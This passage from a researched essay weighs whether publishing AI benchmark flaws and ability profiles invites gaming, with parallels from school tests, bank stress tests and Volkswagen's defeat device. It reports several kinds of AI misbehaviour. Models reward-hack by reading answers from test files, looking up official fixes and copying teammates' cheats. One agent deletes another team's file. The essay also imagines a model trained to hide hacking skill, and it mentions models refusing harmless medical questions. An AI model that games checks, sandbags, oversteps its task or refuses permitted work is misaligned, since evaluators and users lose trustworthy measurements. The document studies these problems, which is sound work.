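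The benchmarks that held up were better designed, for example by clearly separating the model from the checking program. If the two share an environment, a patch can block one way of interfering with the checker, but others remain. The maker has to move the checker to a separate environment, which means rebuilding part of the benchmark.

The researchers repeated the cycle of attack and repair on the four sounder benchmarks, AgentBench, OSWorld, SWE-bench Pro and WebArena. Within three rounds, BenchJack could cheat on fewer than 10% of the tasks in each, and on none in OSWorld and WebArena. A result of zero means only that BenchJack found no further exploits. The attacker and the repairer both ran on Anthropic's Claude Code, so both may have missed exploits that another attacker would find.

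The researchers wrote all these patches themselves. In the main text of their paper, they do not mention warning the maintainers of the ten benchmarks before publication, and there seems to be no public record of how those maintainers responded. No one has compared how often models cheated on these benchmarks before and after the paper. The experiment is good evidence that some benchmarks can be repaired, but it does not show whether publication led to more repairs or more cheating.

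### Flaws that penalise honest models

Benchmark flaws can also lower scores. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (Wang, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026) describes Auto Benchmark Audit, an AI system that checks each task's instructions, software environment and scoring for faults. It looked for major problems, which should make a task unsolvable, such as instructions that require a program nobody installed. It found them in 25.7% of 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks, ranging from 13.2% in mathematics to 42.2% in safety. When the researchers removed the faulty tasks, average performance rose by 9.9% on SWE-bench Verified and 9.6% on Terminal-Bench 2, and some models changed places in the rankings.

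Part of that rise could be misleading. If the system mistook some hard but fair tasks for faulty ones, removing them would also have raised the average. The best check on its accuracy is a comparison with fixes that the maintainers of Terminal-Bench 2 had independently proposed for 22 tasks. Eighteen of those tasks contained 21 problems with the task itself, and the system found 14 exactly and another three in part. It also made ten claims that did not exactly match any of the maintainers' fixes, although some may be real flaws that the maintainers missed. The system could read records of models attempting these tasks, but it had no such records in the audit of 168 benchmarks, so the figure of 25.7% is less certain.

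Lists of faulty tasks could help a developer cheat too. Suppose a task's tests accept only a function with a particular name, which the instructions never mention. A model that hasn't been taught the name will usually fail, but a developer who has read the audit can train a model to use it. This can raise the model's score only on the faulty tasks, and only until the maintainers correct or remove them. Wang, Bianchi and colleagues released their findings for every task, so maintainers and developers have the same information.

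If these flaws had not been published, people would have kept relying on wrong results. *AI Agent Benchmarks Are Broken* (Kang, 2025) reports that fixing bugs in SWE-bench Verified changes 24% of the rankings. On TAU-bench, which tests models in conversations where they also use software tools, an agent that did nothing scored higher than OpenAI's o3-mini.

### How OpenAI abandoned SWE-bench Verified

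SWE-bench Verified was the product of an audit. In the original SWE-bench, released in 2023, a model tries to resolve real problem reports from open-source software projects, and automatic tests check whether its fixes work. Some of those tests were unfair, so OpenAI hired software engineers to review 1,699 of the problems, with three engineers checking each one. The 500 that passed became SWE-bench Verified in August 2024, and AI companies soon routinely reported their scores on it in announcements.

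OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (23 February 2026) announced that the company had stopped reporting scores on the benchmark. OpenAI had at least six engineers review each of the 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious faults in 59.4% of these tasks, or about 82. In 49 of the faulty tasks, the tests required details that the instructions did not specify. In 26, they checked for features that nobody had asked for, and the other seven had miscellaneous problems.

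Those 82 tasks make up 16% of the benchmark. A model that solved all the other tasks and none of these would score 83.6%. The best score at the time was already 80.9%, which left little room for honest improvement. Some models were also passing tasks they should have failed. GPT-5.2 solved 31 that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required an option that the instructions did not clearly ask for, and the model's written reasoning included roughly when the option had appeared, a detail memorized from the project's release notes. In the invented arithmetic benchmark, a model would likewise pass a question it should have failed if its answer matched an error in the answer key.

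OpenAI also found that GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash could each reproduce the original fix or the exact wording of some tasks. The Decoder pointed out a possible strategic motive for the retirement, since a contaminated benchmark can make rivals, especially open-source models, look better. But OpenAI reported contamination in its own model too, and published examples that readers could check against the public tasks.

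OpenAI advised developers to use SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark from Scale AI. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a research organisation, also switched its public dashboard to SWE-bench Pro. CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* explains the switch differently, saying that models were approaching the maximum score on the older tests.

OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of the replacement, SWE-bench Pro, in July 2026, five months after making it, according to Ganhotra's *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (2026). OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes a similar audit of the benchmark's 731 public tasks, on which the best score had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. A researcher working from AI agents' reviews judged 200 tasks (27.4%) broken, and human engineers judged 249 (34.1%) broken. BenchJack had got a near-perfect score on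 SWE-bench Pro between the recommendation and its withdrawal, but OpenAI cited faulty instructions and tests as its reasons for withdrawing.

Ganhotra complains that OpenAI published its conclusion about SWE-bench Pro without saying which tasks were broken. Without a list, nobody outside OpenAI can remove those tasks and recalculate the scores. But a list would also help a developer who wanted to inflate its score, because the engineers found that 9.4% of the tasks had tests so weak that incomplete work could pass.

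Companies continued to use the scores despite the warnings. According to Ganhotra, OpenAI reported a SWE-bench Pro score when it launched GPT-5.5 in April 2026, with a note that laboratories had seen evidence of memorisation. Anthropic added a similar footnote to its results for Claude Opus 4.7.

### Would secrecy have helped?

Secrecy can prevent only cheating that depends on published information, and AI models often find shortcuts by themselves. Researchers call it reward hacking when a model satisfies the scoring rule without doing the intended task. Wang, Li and colleagues cite IQuest-Coder-V1, a coding model whose makers reported a score of 81.4% on SWE-bench. The model had got about a quarter of its correct answers by looking up the official fix in the project's recorded history.

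Models differ greatly in how often they cheat. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026 by the safety-testing company Gray Swan, measures how often AI agents cheat in 25 scenarios. The rate was 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Gray Swan keeps the scenarios private, so the models are unlikely to have learned these particular shortcuts from a published audit. But its definition of cheating includes more than exploiting a scoring rule. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, describes an agent that was supposed to free up shared storage and deleted a file another team was using. The rates therefore measure how readily models break rules in general, which may not match how often each would cheat on a public benchmark.

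Tests of hacking skills come closer to that. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that all five models in one set of cybersecurity tests used shortcuts or forbidden actions. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, warns that such behaviour can make a model look more capable than it is, but does not assume that the models intend to deceive.

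*Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) estimated how much cheating raises benchmark scores by giving 22 models 23 cybersecurity tasks and checking the record of every attempt. Models passed 41.5% of the time on average, but only 26.1% without cheating. Some searched the internet for published solutions, while others read the answers from the test system's files. Strict instructions not to cheat reduced cheating from 33.0% to 8.5%, and models that still cheated relied less on web searches and more on probing the test system. Withholding the solutions would have stopped models from finding them online, but not from exploiting weaknesses in the test system.

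Publication could still make cheating more common. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with 20,111 AI agents based on six leading models. The agents worked in teams and could see their teammates' submissions. In the first round, when there were no submissions to see, 33% cheated. Among those that saw a teammate's cheat succeed, 94% did. The effect carried over to a new problem, where 70% of agents that had seen a cheat succeed earlier cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty record.

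Rejecting a cheat did not fully undo its effect on other agents. After an AI reviewer rejected a teammate's cheat, 34% of agents still cheated. Vaid concludes that catching a cheat is not enough once other agents have seen it.

These are the strongest results in favour of secrecy, because the experiments changed what agents saw and measured how their behaviour changed. But the agents were shown a complete example. An audit that describes a flaw in general terms would probably have a weaker effect, and an ability profile contains no cheat to copy. Working exploit code on a public website could have an effect similar to that in the experiments if agents can search the web during a test.

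### Telling the maintainers first

Computer security has a standard compromise between secrecy and publication, called coordinated disclosure. A researcher who finds a flaw tells the software's maker privately and sets a deadline for fixing it, often 90 days. The researcher publishes the details once the fix is out or the deadline has passed. Without a deadline, some makers would leave the flaw unrepaired for years.

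The closest example to coordinated disclosure in benchmark auditing is *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (Tu, Wang and colleagues, 2026). It used a system called BenchGuard to audit ScienceAgentBench, a set of 102 data-analysis tasks that nine subject experts had already helped to check. The researchers reported 12 defects to the benchmark's authors, who confirmed all of them. In one task, the instructions named one data file but the official solution used another. This was only part of coordinated disclosure, because the benchmark authors' answers served mainly to test BenchGuard's accuracy, and confirming a defect does not fix it.

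Flaws are hard to keep secret for long because such audits are cheap. BenchGuard used five AI models to audit 50 bioinformatics tasks from the BixBench benchmark for less than $15, and it exactly matched 83.3% of the problems that human experts had found there. A developer looking for easy ways to raise its score could run a similar audit on any benchmark whose code is public. Waiting 90 days before publishing a flaw might therefore protect a benchmark from careless imitators, but not from a determined company.

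Fixing a benchmark differs from fixing software in other ways too. When a software company releases a fix, customers have a strong reason to install it because the flaw puts them at risk. But AI developers often run benchmarks themselves, and a developer whose model benefits from a flaw has a reason to keep using the old version. Leaderboard operators would have to require the new version and retest old models, since scores from before and after the fix are not comparable. Some benchmarks come from small academic teams that have moved on to other work, so there may be nobody to prepare a fix.

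Delay also leaves customers choosing models by misleading results. A benchmark that rejects correct answers misleads them until they learn of the flaw, whereas software with a secret flaw usually works normally until somebody attacks it. There is less reason to delay publishing a flaw that only causes correct answers to be marked wrong than one that lets any model get full marks.

### Patching a flaw and changing a mix of abilities

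Advance notice is most useful when the benchmark's maker can act quickly. The maker of the invented contract-law benchmark could replace its loose check for clause numbers with a stricter one in a few days and regrade the stored answers. An exploit based on the old check would then stop working.

The same maker would find it harder to respond to a profile that showed too much dependence on recall. The maker could change the weights if some items depended on other abilities. Recall accounted for between 20% and 80% of the score on each of the four contract tests described earlier, so new weights could produce any overall share in that range. But if recall made up about 80% of the score on every test, changing the weights would not help. The maker would have to write new questions, have lawyers check them and test all the models again. Until then, the published profile would stay accurate,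 and any model trained to exploit it would keep its advantage.

The possible gains also differ greatly. BenchJack's exploits could give a near-perfect score to a model that had solved nothing. A model trained with the help of a profile must still answer the questions, and even choosing training text to match ten benchmarks raised the average score by only 1.7 points. Such training also improves some real ability, even if customers have little use for it. But the training is harder to detect than a copied answer or interference with the checker, which an auditor can often see in the test record.

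The two cases overlap somewhat. Six of the ten benchmarks that BenchJack attacked could not be repaired quickly because their faults lay in the basic design, and their makers face the same kind of rebuilding as the maker of a benchmark that tests the wrong mix of abilities. If makers had 90 days' warning before a profile was published, they would have enough time to change the weights, but probably not to replace most of the questions.

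## What have older testing fields learned from revealing how their tests work?

Schools, banks and carmakers faced predictable tests long before AI developers did, and researchers have sometimes measured how people behaved once they knew what a test rewarded. School exams are the closest parallel to an ability profile, because teachers can learn which skills earn the most points without seeing the questions in advance.

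### School tests that ask for the same skills every year

Each American state publishes standards that list what pupils should learn each school year, such as adding fractions with different denominators. From 2002 the federal No Child Left Behind Act required states to test pupils regularly in reading and mathematics, and penalised schools with persistently poor results. No test can cover every standard, so teachers had good reason to find out which ones were tested most often.

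Jennings and Bearak (2014), in *"Teaching to the Test" in the NCLB Era*, analysed mathematics and English tests from three states. A few standards usually supplied a large share of the points, while the tests consistently left others out. Pupils did better on the standards that had made up a larger part of the test in earlier years, which suggests that teachers had concentrated on them. But test-makers might also keep returning to standards that any teacher would stress, which could explain some of the difference.

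An invented example shows how this can inflate a score. A state has 20 standards, and eight of them account for 80% of the points on its test. Pupils in one class start by getting 60% of questions right on every standard. Their teacher then spends more time on the eight, where they rise to 80%, and less on the other 12, where they fall to 50%. Their test score rises from 60% to 74%, but their average over all 20 standards rises only to 62%.

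Researchers can check how much of a rise in scores is real by giving pupils a second test of the same subject that nobody has prepared them for. Daniel Koretz, a specialist in educational testing, and his colleagues published such a study in 1991, of a large school district that had changed its mathematics test. Third-graders' average score fell by about half a school year when the district switched tests, then recovered within four years. The researchers then gave the old test to a sample of pupils, who scored about half a school year lower than pupils had when the district was still using it.

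Koretz and Sheila Barron found larger gaps in Kentucky in 1998. They compared pupils' gains on the state test, which brought schools rewards or penalties, with their gains on a national test that had no consequences. The table gives the gains in standard deviations.

| Subject and grade | Years | Kentucky's test | National test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, grade 4 | 1992–94 | 0.76 | −0.03 |
| Mathematics, grade 4 | 1992–96 | 0.61 | 0.17 |
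| Mathematics, grade 8 | 1992–96 | 0.52 | 0.13 |

A gain of 0.61 would move an average pupil ahead of about 73% of the original group, and a gain of 0.17 would move them ahead of about 57%. Pupils may try less hard on a test that doesn't count, but that would lower their scores in both years and leave the gain much the same.

Koretz distinguishes two kinds of test preparation that can inflate scores. Reallocation shifts teaching time towards material the test emphasises, and coaching exploits details such as question format. A developer who used an ability profile would be reallocating. *Teaching to the test*, a polemical essay, argues that complaints about such teaching have distracted people from the worse problem of educators cheating on tests used to judge their own performance. Cheating could explain some of the gains in Kentucky, but it does not explain the pattern Jennings and Bearak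 found well, because a teacher who corrects pupils' answer sheets has no reason to favour the standards tested most often in the past.

*Does test preparation mean low quality instruction* (Blazar and Pollard, 2017) describes the view that concentrating on the test can improve teaching if both the test and the standards behind it are demanding and of high quality. Similarly, in the multitask example, publication helped users when the weights matched their needs.

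Teachers and the makers of practice books didn't need a published profile of these tests, because they could count the standards in past papers, much as a developer can profile a benchmark whose items are public. The comparison with AI is weaker in other respects. A teacher has a fixed number of lessons, so more time on fractions means less on geometry, but a developer can pay for more training. A developer can also retrain a model within weeks, while the gains in Kentucky built up over years.

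### The SAT and New York's disclosure law

The College Board publishes detailed specifications for the SAT, its admissions test for American universities, along with its reasons for testing each skill and studies of how well scores predict university grades. It keeps the questions secret while they are in use, and students take the test under supervision. Truong and colleagues treat the SAT as a precedent for their proposal that AI benchmarks combine public design with private content.

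A large coaching industry uses the published specifications. In a 2009 review for an association of admissions counsellors, Derek Briggs put the average benefit of coaching at about 30 points on a scale of 400 to 1600. Coaching also includes practice with old questions and advice on pacing, so knowledge of the test's make-up can explain only part of that gain. An AI developer might gain more from the same knowledge than a student does, because a student has only a few months to prepare and cannot be rebuilt for the test.

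New York went further in 1979 with a law that made testing companies reveal their questions as well as the design of their tests. Once results were out, people who had taken an admissions test in the state could ask for the questions, the correct answers and their own answers. Companies also had to file their research on the tests with the state. The companies objected that they would constantly have to write new questions, and the association that ran the medical schools' admissions test sued to avoid complying.

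Disclosure soon exposed a mistake. The College Board had begun releasing questions from the PSAT, a preliminary version of the SAT, and in 1981 a Florida student named Daniel Lowen showed that the official answer to a question about two joined pyramids was wrong. The correction raised about 240,000 scores. Experts had checked that question before the test, as other experts had done for many of the faulty tasks in AI benchmarks.

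In a study published in 1984, Lawrence Stricker of the Educational Testing Service, which ran the SAT for the College Board, compared students who had access to their disclosed test with students who did not. He found no appreciable difference between the groups when they retook the exam in a different version. His employer had opposed disclosure, so it had little reason to welcome that result.

AI models could benefit much more from old questions than students do. A student may glance at a returned paper once, while a developer can train a model on every released question and generate thousands of variations. Truong and colleagues add that human test-takers have limited memories and are unlikely to spread much of what they saw. That is usually true of a student working alone, but organised groups have collected more. In 1994 the coaching company Kaplan sent employees to take a computer-based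 graduate admissions test, and they remembered so many questions that the Educational Testing Service cut back the test dates.

### Why the Federal Reserve kept its models secret

The US Federal Reserve checks every year whether large banks could survive a severe recession. It invents a scenario, with rising unemployment and falling house prices for example, and uses 21 linked models to project each bank's income and losses over nine quarters. The result feeds into the amount of capital the bank must hold, meaning shareholders' money that can absorb losses. The Federal Reserve's *Enhanced Transparency and Public Accountability of the Supervisory Stress Test Models* (2025) gives the calculation behind this requirement, called the stress capital buffer:

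buffer = starting capital ratio − lowest projected ratio + four quarters of planned dividends

If a bank starts with capital equal to 12% of its risk-weighted assets, the test projects a low point of 9.4%, and planned dividends come to 0.5%, its buffer is 3.1%. A bank that reduced its projected losses could pay out more money or make more loans.

*Model Secrecy and Stress Tests* (2020), a post on a Duke University website, quotes a 2016 speech in which Daniel Tarullo, then a Fed governor, explained the case for keeping the Fed's stress-test models secret. He said that if the models were fully disclosed, banks could design their portfolios around them and "take risks in areas not well-captured by the stress test". Suppose the models project losses of 6% on one kind of loan and 3% on another, although the two are equally risky. A bank that knew this could move $10 billion from the first to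 the second and cut its projected losses by $300 million without becoming any safer.

From 2019 the Fed revealed a little more, including the general structure of the models, the main variables in each, and how the models treated some hypothetical loan portfolios. This was roughly as informative as an ability profile. Banks still complained that they could not predict their results, and in December 2024 industry groups sued. According to *Fed agrees to unveil stress-test models in transparency U-turn*, the Fed agreed in a court filing the following May to disclose the models in full. ABA Banking Journal's *Fed advances proposal to add transparency to large bank stress tests* (2025) reports that the Fed's governors voted 6–1 for a detailed proposal that October. The Fed published the models' equations, variables, coefficients and known limitations with the proposal. A bank can now calculate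 how a change in its loans would affect its result, but nobody could make such a calculation for a benchmark from a rough list of the abilities it measures.

### What the Fed adopted in 2026

The Fed's governors approved the final rules on 30 September 2026, again by 6–1. *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios* (Campbell, 2026) reports that the Fed will ask for public comment on its scenarios and models every year and average each bank's results over two years. *美联储6比1投票通过压力测试改革* (鲍奕龙 [Bao Yilong]), a Chinese news report on the vote, adds that averaging begins in 2028 and that the Fed expects the changes to make capital requirements about 50% less volatile without materially changing their overall level. Banks with large trading businesses will also face two market shocks each year, and the Fed will count whichever causes the larger loss, which should make it harder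 to arrange a portfolio around a single shock.

Supporters of disclosure accept that banks might respond to it. Guynn, in a paper published by the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston, argues that much so-called gaming is "indistinguishable from compliance", like driving just under a posted speed limit. He is more persuaded by the Fed's narrower worry that banks might change their results without changing their risks, but he does not think it justifies secrecy. Randal Quarles, who supervised banks for the Fed from 2017 to 2021, also favoured openness. He accepted that banks might game a disclosed test and thought that supervisors could watch for it (Hintze, 2026).

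Michael Barr, the governor who voted against the final rules, raises a different objection in Barr (2026), *Statements on Stress Test Capital Buffer Extension*, arguing that seeking comment on the models makes the tests "stagnate". The Fed had just decided to keep banks' existing buffers until 2027 so it could take account of comments on the models first. Barr wanted to calculate new buffers from the banks' current risks. A benchmark maker who consulted developers before every change to the benchmark's weights would face similar delays, and developers could use that time to train for the old weights.

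Publishing draft scenarios early raises a separate problem, because a bank could adjust its balance sheet to suit them. But public comment can improve the scenarios. FindKnowDo's *FRB Finalizes 2026 Bank Stress Tests* reports that the Fed made several changes to its draft 2026 scenarios after receiving comments and newer financial data. To leave time for comments, the 2025 proposal moved the date of the balance sheet under test from 31 December to 30 September. Banks would then see a scenario published in October too late to rearrange the assets being tested.

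It is too soon to tell whether banks are gaming the published models. *Banks ace stress test, but no capital changes at stake* (Campbell, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the largest banks' total capital fell by less under the test than in any year since 2020. A milder scenario or stronger balance sheets could also explain this, and banks had little to gain from gaming that year's test because their capital buffers were frozen.

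Even good data on banks would not settle whether disclosure makes AI benchmarks easier to game. The Fed can inspect a bank's accounts and order changes, while a benchmark maker usually cannot see how a developer trained its model. Gaming may also do more damage in banking, because a bank that moves into risks the Fed's models don't capture can become more likely to fail, while a developer that drills its AI model on recall mostly wastes effort.

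### When secrecy discourages useful lending

*Model Secrecy and Stress Tests* (Leitner and Williams, 2023) analyses a drawback of secrecy using a mathematical model. Banks in the model game the stress test if they know how it works, but if they don't, they may avoid socially useful investments for fear of failing.

Suppose a bank could earn 4 from lending to small businesses, but failing the regulator's test would cost it 20. The test uses a secret model, and the bank thinks there is a 30% chance that the loans would make it fail. The expected cost is 6, which is more than the bank would earn, so it turns down sound borrowers. The regulator could fix this by revealing that such loans do well under the model, but then banks would also learn where to take excessive risks. It could also make the test easier. If the chance of failure fell to 10%, the expected cost would be 2 and the bank would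 lend.

An easier test also lets weaker banks through, but Leitner and Williams show that some disclosure can still be best if a shortage of capital would do little harm or if banks have a strong appetite for risk. The simplest good policy is a cutoff, where the regulator reveals the model on one side of a threshold and hides it on the other. So a regulator should decide how much to disclose and how hard to make the test at the same time.

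The same fear could affect AI developers facing a secret safety test. A company that does not know how the test treats medical questions might make its model refuse harmless ones about drug doses. A published profile could reassure the company, or the evaluator could set a more lenient pass mark. Leitner and Williams's argument applies less well to ordinary leaderboards, where a company with a low score loses publicity but can still sell its model.

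### Cars that recognised the test

Regulators traditionally measured car exhaust in a laboratory by running the car on rollers through a fixed sequence of speeds. They made the whole procedure public so that every manufacturer faced the same conditions. In September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency accused Volkswagen of installing software that detected the test from signs such as the position of the steering wheel, the car's speed and how long the engine had been running. The software turned the emission controls fully on during the test and weakened them on the road, where the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Volkswagen had installed it in about 11 million cars worldwide.

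Researchers at West Virginia University had found the discrepancy by driving three diesel cars on ordinary roads with portable instruments. They reported in 2014 that a Volkswagen Jetta exceeded the American limit by a factor of 15 to 35 and a Passat by a factor of 5 to 20, while a BMW X5 mostly stayed within it. BMW had access to the same public test procedure, so publishing it made the fraud possible but not inevitable.

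Manufacturers also exploited the procedure without such software, by making cars that did especially well under its gentle conditions. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, found that European cars' real carbon dioxide emissions exceeded the official figures by about 9% in 2001 and about 40% in 2015. This gradually widening gap is a better parallel than the software to training for a benchmark's mix of abilities. In 2017, Europe added tests on public roads, where traffic and weather vary and there is no fixed sequence for software to detect.

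The Volkswagen software resembles the fingerprints Gallego found in AI-written programs, which ran a special fast path under the test conditions. An ability profile would not help anyone build such software, because a list of abilities does not show when a test is under way. Cars on sale are also easier to check than hosted AI models. Anyone can buy a car and measure its exhaust, but a company can alter a hosted model on its servers at any time.

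### Public rules and secret photographs

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has tested commercial face recognition software for more than two decades. It publishes its procedures, error measures and detailed results, including differences in accuracy between demographic groups, but it withholds the test photographs, often even after an evaluation ends. Truong and colleagues consider this arrangement widely trusted, partly because NIST sells no competing product.

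Developers' programs improved greatly under these rules. NIST reported in 2018 that the best programs failed to find the right person in 0.2% of searches, compared with 4% in 2014. The developers had not seen the photographs, so memorisation cannot explain the improvement. But they knew what kinds of photographs NIST used, such as police portraits and visa pictures, and could collect similar ones for training. A program that excels at police portraits might still do badly with blurred images from a security camera. Keeping the photographs secret does little to prevent this, but NIST limits the risk by running separate tests for different uses and kinds of image.

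AI evaluators often cannot copy the most important part of this arrangement. Companies give NIST their software, and NIST runs it on its own computers, so the photographs never leave the institute. But most leading AI models run only on their developers' servers, so an evaluator has to send every question there. If an evaluator tests ten companies' models on 500 secret questions, all ten companies receive the full set and could store it for later training. The evaluator can forbid this by contract but has no easy way to check that a company has complied.

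## What should evaluators publish, and what should they withhold?

Few AI evaluators can copy NIST's arrangement, but all must choose how much to disclose about their benchmarks. Researchers who profile somebody else's benchmark face the same choice. Kim and colleagues published their profiles along with the code. They considered the risk low because repeating the procedure takes a lot of computing power and because openness exposes hidden shortcuts.

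### What it costs to make a profile

The slowest step in Benchmark Profiling is working out which weights matter for an ability. According to the paper, this took about 25 minutes on eight Nvidia A100 GPUs. That is about 3.3 GPU-hours, or 33 for ten abilities. Zeroing the weights takes another five minutes on one GPU, which brings the total to about 34 GPU-hours if it has to be repeated for every ability. But the paper's figure for the whole analysis is "a few GPU-hours", which would make more sense if the 25 minutes covered all ten abilities.

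Rental prices vary, but 34 chip-hours would cost $68 at an assumed $2 per hour, or $340 at $10. Neither amount would stop a company competing for first place on a leaderboard, and $68 would hardly stop a student. If computing grows in proportion to the number of weights, a model with 400 billion weights would need about 1,700 chip-hours, or $3,400 at the lower price. That is still far less than the hundreds of thousands of dollars OpenAI reportedly spent on a single benchmark result.

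The argument also has a logical problem, because the cost of the procedure only limits who can make new profiles, and anyone can read the ones in the paper for free. If making a profile were extremely expensive, publishing one would give someone who wanted to cheat something they could not otherwise get, so publication would be riskier.

The main expense comes later, when a developer trains a model to exploit the profile. Nathan Lambert writes in his newsletter that raising scores is expensive, but that developers have a much clearer method for it than anyone has for creating meaningful benchmarks (Lambert (2026), in *Artificial Analysis v5 and the benchmarker's dilemma*). If he is right, training budgets limit gaming more than ignorance of what a benchmark rewards does.

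### Who benefits from openness?

Kim and colleagues' other argument is stronger, although a profile does not expose every shortcut. For example, it can show that a logic test depends little on deduction, but not that the longest answer is usually correct. Publishing profiles most helps people who could not easily find such a mismatch themselves, such as customers, journalists and small research teams. Large AI companies can profile public benchmarks themselves, so withholding profiles would mainly preserve their advantage.

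HELM Safety, a safety leaderboard from Stanford, averages scores from five sets of questions and publishes every model's result on every question, so outsiders can audit it. In *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026) used these results to ask whether the leaderboard measures a single tendency to refuse harmful requests. Four of the five sets seemed relevant, but models passed 92–94% of the questions on three of them, which left too little variation to study. On the fourth, HarmBench, they passed 67%.

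The researchers took the results of 81 models on 398 HarmBench questions, hid a fifth of the results, and tried to predict them with item response theory. The best version with a single ability gave the actual outcomes a typical probability of about 72%, and a version with three abilities gave them about 77%. The three abilities corresponded to direct harmful requests, harmful requests inside a longer scenario, and requests to reproduce copyrighted text. The first two correlated at 0.79, but the copyright ability correlated with them at only 0.45 and 0.60, probably because a model can't recite lyrics it didn't memorise in training, even if it is willing to.

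This also changed how developers compared. Among OpenAI and Anthropic models with the same overall refusal ability, 13 questions favoured one company's models over the other's. When the researchers matched models on each of the three abilities separately, only one did. Some apparent differences between the companies may therefore come from averaging unlike questions, although Stewart and colleagues warn that their matching could also hide real differences. Two AI judges scored all the answers. Google, which competes with both companies, funded the work and employs three of the researchers.

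The same audit could help a developer game HarmBench. Copyright questions make up a quarter of the items. Suppose a model passes half of those and 80% of the rest, for a score of 72.5%. Adding a filter that blocks famous lyrics and book passages could let it pass all the copyright questions and score 85%, but it would be no more likely to refuse a request for help with a chemical weapon. The filter is an improvement for songwriters, but it would mislead anyone who reads the score as a measure of how often the model refuses harmful requests. A reader of the audit would know to ask for the three scores separately.

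### Weighing misuse against defence

Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, offer a general method for deciding whether publishing research helps people who would misuse it more than people who would prevent misuse. They wrote after a dispute over GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in stages from February 2019 because it feared people would use the model to mass-produce fake news and reviews. Critics of the delay borrowed arguments from coordinated disclosure in computer security. Shevlane and Dafoe reply that this practice depends on features of software that other fields may lack.

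They argue that publication helps attackers little if they could have discovered the same thing alone, or lack the skill and resources to use it. It helps most those in a "Goldilocks zone", who are capable enough to apply the knowledge but not to discover it. The benefit to defenders depends mainly on whether they already know about the problem, whether an effective fix exists, and how hard it is to get everyone to adopt it. A software patch can reach millions of computers automatically, but when a researcher showed in 2003 how to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key, the only complete remedy was to replace the lock system.

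When a benchmark's questions are public, the Goldilocks zone is small, containing developers who have money for training but lack the staff or interest to profile the benchmark themselves. It includes even the largest companies when the questions are private, because they cannot run the profiling procedure without them. Whether to publish a profile therefore matters most for private benchmarks, which are also the ones that only the test-maker can profile in detail.

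Misuse of a published ability profile is harder to defend against than a software flaw but easier than the master-key problem. A benchmark maker can introduce new weights quickly, but new questions take longer, and auditors would struggle to detect training guided by a profile. Spreading a fix is still easier than replacing locks in thousands of buildings, because a leaderboard operator can require the new version for every model.

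Shevlane and Dafoe reject a common excuse for publishing, that another group would soon publish the same thing. They think researchers should ask what decision they would want the whole field to make. One profile of GSM8K changes little, but if researchers profiled every major benchmark, developers would have a guide to raising scores on all of them, and customers would have an equally complete guide to interpreting those scores.

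The framework only compares how much publication helps people misuse research with how much it helps others prevent that misuse. Shevlane and Dafoe deliberately leave out other benefits, such as scientific progress. The framework is therefore a poor guide on its own here, because the main benefit of publishing an ability profile is that fewer people draw the wrong conclusions from a score, even when nobody is cheating. The possible harm is also much smaller than in most of their examples, which include dangerous viruses and attacks on oil facilities.

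### Publishing everything

HELM, the wider project that includes HELM Safety, is the standard example of openness. Truong and colleagues describe a version with 42 kinds of task and seven measures, including accuracy, fairness and robustness, for which Stanford published the prompts, the models' answers and the scoring programs. The best argument for publishing all this is that outsiders can find mistakes the makers missed or had no reason to look for. Stewart and colleagues did not need permission for their audit, and they say similar checks are cheap enough to repeat whenever a developer releases a model.

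The objection to full openness is contamination, since nobody can make a published question secret again. Supporters answer that benchmark makers should keep adding new questions. This requires steady funding, and each addition makes new scores harder to compare with old ones. Openness also has legal and ethical limits. For example, HELM's medical version withholds some items to protect patients' privacy.

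An ability profile adds little risk under this policy, because developers already have the questions and can train on similar material directly. A benchmark maker that publishes everything else has almost no reason to withhold the profile.

### Keeping everything private

Scale AI does not publish the expert-written questions behind its SEAL leaderboards, and it may exclude models whose developers could have seen them during earlier tests. Supporters of full secrecy argue that a score on hidden questions is worth more than one that outsiders can reproduce, because modern AI models can memorise almost anything on the internet. Truong and colleagues rate the openness of SEAL's design as low to moderate.

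The main objection is that outsiders must trust the company, because they cannot check whether a question is faulty, whether the test measures what its name suggests, or whether it favours buyers of Scale AI's training data. Benchmarks that developers run on their own models are even harder to check. Ganhotra points out that OpenAI announced a score of 73.1% for GPT-5.5 on a test called "Expert-SWE (Internal)", compared with 68.5% for GPT-5.4, without disclosing what was in the test or giving results for any competitor. Anthropic and the coding company Cursor have also advertised results on their own internal tests. Leaked questions cannot inflate these scores if the companies guard the tests well, but readers cannot tell what a gain of 4.6 points means.

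Governments may have better reasons for secrecy. Britain's AI Safety Institute (2024), since renamed the AI Security Institute, wrote that details of its methods "are kept confidential to prevent the risk of manipulation if revealed". It planned to publish only selected results. The institute's *Our Research Agenda* instead says that it does not describe all its methods because the work is sensitive. It mentions more than 80 automated tests of hacking skills and 50 tasks on whether an AI system could copy itself across the internet, but gives no details of its work on dual-use science, which is research with both peaceful and harmful uses.

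Manipulation is a particular concern in tests of dangerous abilities, because a developer may want a low score. Suppose a hacking test depended mostly on recognising known software flaws. A developer who knew this could train its model to miss those flaws while leaving its other hacking skills intact. The model would look safe but remain dangerous, which is worse than an undeserved place on a leaderboard. AISI also works directly with developers and government officials, so they can learn things from it privately that a customer reading a public leaderboard cannot.

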